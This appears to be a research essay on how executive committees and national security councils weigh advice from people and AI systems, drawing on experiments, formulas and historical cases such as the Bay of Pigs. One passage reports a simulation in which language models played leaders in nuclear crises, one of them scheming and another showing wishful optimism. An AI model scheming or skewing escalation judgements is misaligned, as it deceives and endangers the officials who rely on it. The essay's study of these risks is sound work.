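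If individuals give advice a weight of 0.30, Schultze and colleagues' formula for larger groups predicts that a group of seven will give it a weight of only 0.075. The committee's error variance would then be 0.49, slightly lower than the 0.51 of a single member who gave the advice a weight of 0.30. Copying the AI system's answer without meeting would result in an error variance of 0.25.

| AI adviser's typical error compared with a member's | Best weight for the committee | Error variance at the best weight | Committee that gives 0.075 | One member who gives 0.30 |
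|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| The same | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Twice as large | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

A committee reaches about the same result whatever adviser it has, so it gains little from a good adviser but is also protected from a bad one. That protection could matter when the adviser is an AI. Heise's *AI as boss* describes a simulation of the American car industry in which GPT-4o ran a company better than 344 students and bank managers on many measures but coped badly with unexpected events. An AI adviser that is twice as good as a director in an ordinary quarter may be worse than that director in a crisis.

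The weight of 0.075 is the least certain number. The formula is untested on groups this large, and it predicts that groups follow advice less than individuals do, whereas Chiang and colleagues' groups followed an AI tool more. If the committee gave the AI system a weight of 0.30, as one person does in the illustration, the committee's error variance would also be 0.30. That individual weight may be too low for an AI adviser, since people forecasting with a company's AI system gave it a fitted weight of 0.65. Starting from 0.65, the formula gives the committee a weight of 0.16 and an error variance of 0.41, compared with 0.23 for a single member.

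The effect of advice also depends on whether members' errors are related and whether members defer to one person. If the seven members' errors were unrelated, their own answer would have an error variance of 0.14. Giving the AI adviser a weight of 0.075 would reduce that to 0.12, and the best possible weight would reduce it to 0.09, so giving good advice too little weight would do very little harm. If everyone instead defers to a chief executive who gives advice a weight of 0.19, as the powerful participants in See and colleagues' study did, the error variance is 0.67, which is worse than the committee's answer without an adviser.

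The AI system may also share some of the members' errors. If the committee's and the system's errors have a correlation of about 0.5, the lowest achievable error variance rises from 0.17 to 0.24. A committee that barely listens would have an error variance of 0.52, so it still loses a lot of accuracy, but somewhat less than in the original illustration. None of this applies directly to a choice between options, such as whether to close a factory.

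### The predictions

"Moderate" support below means there are good experiments or field data, but on people or groups unlike executive committees and boards. "Weak" means the prediction rests on a single study, conflicting results or inference.

| Prediction | Support | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An executive committee that has agreed on a figure will move less towards an outsider's figure than its members would if they worked alone | Moderate | Pairs did this in every comparable experiment in 2012 and 2019, but those pairs were mostly students with little at stake |
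| The larger the committee, the less it will move | Weak | This extends a formula that fits pairs |
| A chief executive who has the last word will give advice less weight than a less powerful person would | Moderate | Several experiments agree on the direction, but they made people feel powerful with a short writing exercise |
| After poor results, chief executives will seek advice from people who resemble them | Moderate | A large survey supports it directly, but the evidence is correlational |
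| Outside directors who read management's proposal first will stay too close to it | Weak | The evidence comes from individuals and is mixed |
| A committee that sees an AI system's answer before it settles its own will follow that answer more than one person would, and a committee that settles first will follow it less | Weak | It would reconcile two experiments that conflict, but no experiment has varied the order for both groups and individuals |
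| Discussion among colleagues will restrain an AI system's optimism about a rising market | Weak | The Nvidia experiment covered one stock for one month, and no group in it used ChatGPT |

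## What the findings predict for national security councils

A national security council consists of the ministers and officials responsible for a country's defence and foreign policy. In some countries the council makes the decisions, while in others it only advises the person who makes them. The research on advice predicts different mistakes in the two cases.

### Who decides

Congress created the US National Security Council in 1947 as an interdepartmental body to advise the president, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council*. The statute, published on GovInfo, lists the Council's first function as to "advise the President" on integrating the government's policies, and it requires the Council to work as the president directs. Congress has the power to declare war, but within the executive branch one person decides, and the Council's members cannot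 outvote the president.

In Israel, a group decides whether to go to war. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *The War on Hamas*, which describes the law as of October 2023, only the government can decide to go to war or to start a military action that is almost certain to lead to one. It can delegate the decision to a committee of ministers known as the security cabinet, and in 2018 it did so permanently. The prime minister chairs the committee, which must include the ministers of defence, justice, national security and finance. It had nine members in October 2023.

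Israel has also tried a smaller group. In May 2018 the Knesset, its parliament, gave the prime minister and defence minister the authority to declare war without the rest of the cabinet. It revoked this later that year by 77 votes to 16, according to Jewish News' *Knesset restores war powers to cabinet, saying PM can’t act alone*. Yet in August 2022 and May 2023 a prime minister and a defence minister launched major operations without asking the cabinet. The attorney general accepted this because defence officials had persuaded her that the operations were far from certain to lead to war. Two ministers who must agree are the closest real counterpart of the laboratory pairs, although one of them leads the government.

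### How the prediction changes

When a security cabinet takes advice from an intelligence agency, an allied government or an AI system, the cabinet is the judge and the source is the adviser, so the results on groups apply fairly directly. If nine ministers agree on an estimate before they hear the adviser, Schultze and colleagues' formula for larger groups predicts that they will give the advice a weight of 0.06, compared with 0.30 for one person. The best weight would be 0.36 if the ministers' errors had a correlation of 0.5.

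But many ministers probably have no estimate of their own. The Israel Democracy Institute notes that the prime minister and the National Security Council largely determine what material cabinet members receive. A minister who first sees the question in a plan from the prime minister and the army is much like an outside director reading management's proposal, and may stay too close to the plan.

When a president decides, the president is the judge and the council's agreed view is the advice. Judges in the 2012 and 2019 experiments gave a pair's advice hardly any more weight than one person's, so a president might treat the agreed view of seven advisers as one more opinion. Suppose the president and each adviser have an error variance of 1, the advisers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the president's errors are unrelated to theirs. The president should then give the agreed view a weight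 of 0.64, which would reduce the error variance to 0.36. A weight of 0.30 would reduce it only to 0.54.

When an outsider's estimate reaches the president only through the council, both the council and the president may discount it. Suppose a president thinks there is a 40 percent chance that an adversary will back down, and seven advisers have agreed on 50 percent. An intelligence agency then tells the advisers that the chance is 80 percent. If they give the agency a weight of 0.075, they move to about 52 percent. If the president gives their figure a weight of 0.30, the president moves to just under 44 percent, compared with 43 without the agency. A president who heard only the agency, and gave it the same weight, would have moved to 52 percent. These weights come from students and a formula, and no one has measured them in a real council.

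### How much presidents listened

*Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2024) uses records of 2,685 meetings in which American presidents discussed foreign policy with advisers between 1947 and 1988. A research assistant coded every contribution in a sample of 258 meetings. About one in three of the presidents' contributions asked somebody else for information, ideas or recommendations. Advisers disagreed with another participant in 15 percent of their contributions, and 64 percent of the meetings included some debate. Some of the presidents' questions may have been for show, but these figures suggest that presidents often had not made up their minds before the meetings.

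Jost and colleagues then used biographical details such as party and career to estimate how hawkish each participant was, meaning how readily the person favoured using force. Advisers in the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72 percent more likely than those in the 20th to recommend coercion or conflict. Meetings where hawks spoke more also produced more conflictual decisions towards adversaries, which range from threats to the use of force. Going from the most dovish mix of speakers to the most hawkish raised the predicted number of such decisions per meeting from 0.14 to 0.42. The president's own hawkishness made almost no difference (0.26 to 0.28), but the data covered only eight presidents.

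Presidents did not simply appoint advisers who thought as they did, since differences between administrations accounted for only about 4 to 18 percent of the variation in participants' hawkishness. Presidents might also have invited hawks when they already intended to be tough, so Jost and colleagues adjusted for each meeting's agenda. When they looked beyond the meetings, at 501 months of American involvement in militarised disputes, hawkish senior advisers were again associated with more conflict. Hawks may still have spoken up more on days when the news was alarming.

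The meeting records suggest that presidents do listen to their advisers, even though people who feel powerful give advice less weight in the laboratory. Jost and colleagues found that hawkish advisers influenced experienced presidents as much as inexperienced ones. They had taken the possibility that experienced leaders are harder to sway from *No Substitute for Experience* (Saunders, 2017), which studied the balance of experience between leaders and advisers.

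A president can be swayed by advice without using it well. The records show that decisions depended on who was talking, but not that accurate advice carried more weight. A president who follows whichever side speaks most may do worse than one who discounts every side.

### Groupthink and its tests

Janis's account of groupthink included resistance to advice long before anyone measured it in pairs. According to a summary in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, a group that has chosen a course of action ignores new information about its risks and makes little attempt to use experts. The later experiments on consensus before advice tested a similar idea.

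Janis developed the theory of groupthink by contrasting American policy failures, such as the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam, with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviews the attempts to test it on historical cases. Tetlock (1979) analysed leaders' public statements and found that in the groupthink cases they spoke more simplistically about the issues and more warmly of their own group, as the theory predicts, but were no more negative about their opponents. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) scored 19 international crises between 1947 and 1973 for seven symptoms of poor decision making. The more symptoms there were, the worse the outcome was for American interests and the more international conflict increased.

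Tetlock and colleagues (1992) compared historians' accounts of ten decisions with an ideal pattern of groupthink and with other patterns of good and bad decision making. The results confirmed Janis's classification of his original seven cases. They also suggested that faults in how a group is organised and runs its meetings lead its members to seek agreement, whereas cohesion, which Janis had emphasised, was only weakly linked to agreement-seeking. This fits Minson and Mueller's claim that a group does not need to be close-knit to shut out advice.

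McCauley (1989) counted how many of eight suspected causes of groupthink were present in each case, and the counts don't separate good decisions from bad ones very well. The decisions before Pearl Harbor had only three of the eight and count as groupthink, while the choice of a naval blockade in the missile crisis had five and does not. McCauley thought the best predictors were insulation from outsiders, a leader who promotes a favoured option, and members with similar backgrounds and views. The same group can apparently fall into groupthink on one question and avoid it on the next. In the missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers agreed quickly that they needed a tough military response, which McCauley classed as groupthink, and then deliberated carefully about what form it should take.

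This evidence is limited for such a famous theory. *Twenty Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* counts fewer than two dozen empirical investigations, and *Beyond Fiasco* criticizes the model for mostly addressing major failures. Historians who know that a policy failed may also describe the meetings that produced it more harshly. None of these tests compares a council with a president working alone.

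### A late objection to the Bay of Pigs

One meeting during the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion resembled the experiments. On 4 April 1961, less than two weeks before the landing, Kennedy brought Senator William Fulbright, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, into a meeting of senior officials. Fulbright spoke strongly against the operation, which the government had been preparing for about a year. Kennedy then asked the officials for their opinions, and most supported the plan.

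Scholars still disagree about what the officials privately thought. Janis seems to have believed that members of such groups mostly come to accept the group's view. McCauley concluded that the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions involved compliance, in which members agree in public without being persuaded. The experience of the historian Arthur Schlesinger, then a White House aide, supports McCauley's reading. He had doubts about the Bay of Pigs invasion and later reproached himself for keeping quiet in the meetings.

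If the officials had come to believe in the plan, the remedy would have been to hear Fulbright earlier. If some of them had private doubts, hearing him earlier might have achieved little, because they would still have had to contradict their colleagues. In that case, it would have helped to ask each official for a written opinion before and after Fulbright spoke. Weight of advice cannot detect this kind of failure, because a group's joint answer can stay the same even when several members have changed their minds.

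A leader can also keep an objection out of the discussion. Jost and colleagues cite Lyndon Johnson, who excluded his vice president, Hubert Humphrey, from deliberations on Vietnam in 1965 after Humphrey opposed escalation.

### Multiple advocacy

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the political scientist Alexander George argued that a president should turn officials' differences into a managed debate rather than wait for officials to settle them. Under his proposal, the president has to make sure that somebody argues for each interesting option, make up for differences in advocates' resources, and spot breakdowns in the process early enough to correct them. Advocates usually come from inside the government, but George allowed for bringing in outsiders when necessary.

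In the terms of the advice experiments, multiple advocacy gives a president several separate recommendations instead of one agreed one. A president who hears that three advisers put the chance of a Soviet retreat at 20, 50 and 80 percent learns how far they disagree, which an agreed figure of 50 would hide. An outsider's estimate also reaches the president without first passing through a council that may discount it.

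George thought the system had been useful in three cases: Indochina in 1954, the plan for a shared NATO nuclear force, and the missile crisis. These are one scholar's readings of selected cases, and McCauley's division of the missile crisis suggests that the advisers had settled the most important question before the debate began. Research on advice finds that single judges favour advisers who agree with one another, so a president listening to a debate may follow the larger camp even if its members all rely on the same mistaken report.

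Appointing a devil's advocate is easier, since it takes only one person. A later review, *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, concludes that this helps somewhat against conformity but has serious practical difficulties. Israel's Amidror Commission, which reported on the security cabinet's work in December 2016, recommended an intermediate approach in which ministers would assess several relevant alternatives before setting the goals of a military operation.

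### Whether groups correct hawkish biases

Debate helps only if it corrects the errors people bring to it, and it doesn't seem to correct some biases common in foreign policy. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Kertzer and colleagues (2022) ran three large group experiments on biases that earlier researchers had linked to hawkish choices. Reactive devaluation means thinking less of a proposal because an adversary made it. People with an intentionality bias are too quick to read harm as deliberate. And people who face losses take risks they would otherwise avoid, for example by preferring an even chance of losing 250 square kilometres of territory to a certain loss of 100.

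Groups were as susceptible to these biases as individuals. Groups with a hierarchy, roughly the American arrangement, were not significantly more or less biased than groups whose members decided as equals, roughly the Israeli one. Diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

In Charness and colleagues' study, by contrast, groups of three did far better than individuals on the card problem, where a member could prove the right answer to the others. Nobody can prove that an adversary's offer is sincere, and someone who prefers a gamble to a certain loss may not be making a mistake. So a council will probably be better than a president alone at finding an error in a casualty estimate, but no better at judging what the other side intends.

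Reactive devaluation also resembles advice discounting, because people judge a message by who sent it. If groups show it as much as individuals do, a council's extra resistance to advice presumably comes from having its own answer rather than from greater suspicion of outsiders. This is an inference, because the experiments did not measure weight of advice.

### AI advice on security questions

No published experiment appears to have given a council-like group and individuals the same AI advice on a security question. The closest studies lack either a group or an adviser.

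The best evidence on officials is still the study of 70 national-security professionals who resisted algorithmic advice, but they worked alone. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) had teams of human experts act as National Security Council decision makers, who recommended a response to the president in a crisis between the United States and China. However, the AI in the scenario was a weapon system, not an adviser. The researchers told each team that the weapon was either more or less accurate and that its crew had either more or less training, then compared the experts' choices with those of language models playing the same game. The same design could test how teams take advice if the researchers gave them an AI system's assessment of the crisis and varied its accuracy.

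Other simulations, which put language models in charge, show what kind of adviser a council might get, but not how people would use its advice. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), recent models played leaders in simulated nuclear crises, and their behaviour differed systematically. Anthropic's Claude managed escalation in a way that resembled sophisticated human behaviour, Google's Gemini schemed, and OpenAI's GPT was too optimistic, much like people engaged in wishful thinking.

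These differences affect how useful an AI adviser is to a council. If the ministers are already too hopeful that the other side will give in, an optimistic model will not correct them. A model with a different bias could, but it could also push them towards a mistake they would not otherwise have made. A country's choice of AI supplier could therefore change the advice its leaders receive in a crisis.

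*AI Arms and Influence* reports that militaries already use AI systems for logistics, intelligence analysis and decision support, and predicts that these systems will play a growing role in choosing targets and assessing escalation. Council members may therefore receive an AI system's estimate in an intelligence briefing without recognising it as such. In that case, their attitude to AI matters less than their trust in the agency that briefs them.

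### Overriding the system or leaning on it

A council could override an AI adviser that is more accurate than its members, as the results on pairs and human advisers suggest. Or it could follow the adviser too readily, using it to break a tie or to confirm what most members already think, as some groups did with the criminal risk-scoring tool. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) cites Hirsh's warning about over-reliance on AI assessments, even in nuclear warfare, and about shorter decision times. Short deadlines would make it more tempting to let the system break a tie.

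Somebody who could watch the meetings, or read good minutes, could tell which mistake was likelier.

| What an observer would see | Likelier mistake | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Members agree on an answer before the system's estimate arrives | Overriding | Consistent for pairs with human advisers, very limited for AI |
| The meeting opens with the system's estimate | Leaning on it | One experiment with online groups |
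| Members are still divided when time runs out | Leaning on it, as a tiebreaker | Chat logs from the same experiment |
| Most members share a view, and the system agrees with it | Leaning on it, as confirmation | Quiz teams, and groups choosing what to read |
| Nobody in the room can check the system's reasoning | Leaning on it | Inferred from two experiments that differ in many other ways |
| Members have long experience of making forecasts themselves | Overriding | One study of professionals working alone, before ChatGPT |

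These conditions can combine. A cabinet that has agreed on an operation may dismiss a system's warning against it, then cite the same system a week later when its estimate is favourable. The likely mistake would then depend on the system's answer, so researchers would need to compare how often ministers accept welcome and unwelcome estimates, because an overall count of how often the cabinet followed the system would miss the problem.

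Under the American arrangement, the president can create either problem alone. A president whose advisers are split may use the system to settle the disagreement, or one department may bring the system's output to the meeting to support its own case. If only the Defense Department can run the system, the department gains the kind of advantage George wanted presidents to offset. Giving the State Department and the intelligence agencies the same access would help, and so would requiring anyone who cites an estimate to show the question they asked. Otherwise an official could rephrase the question until the answer suited them and report only that answer.
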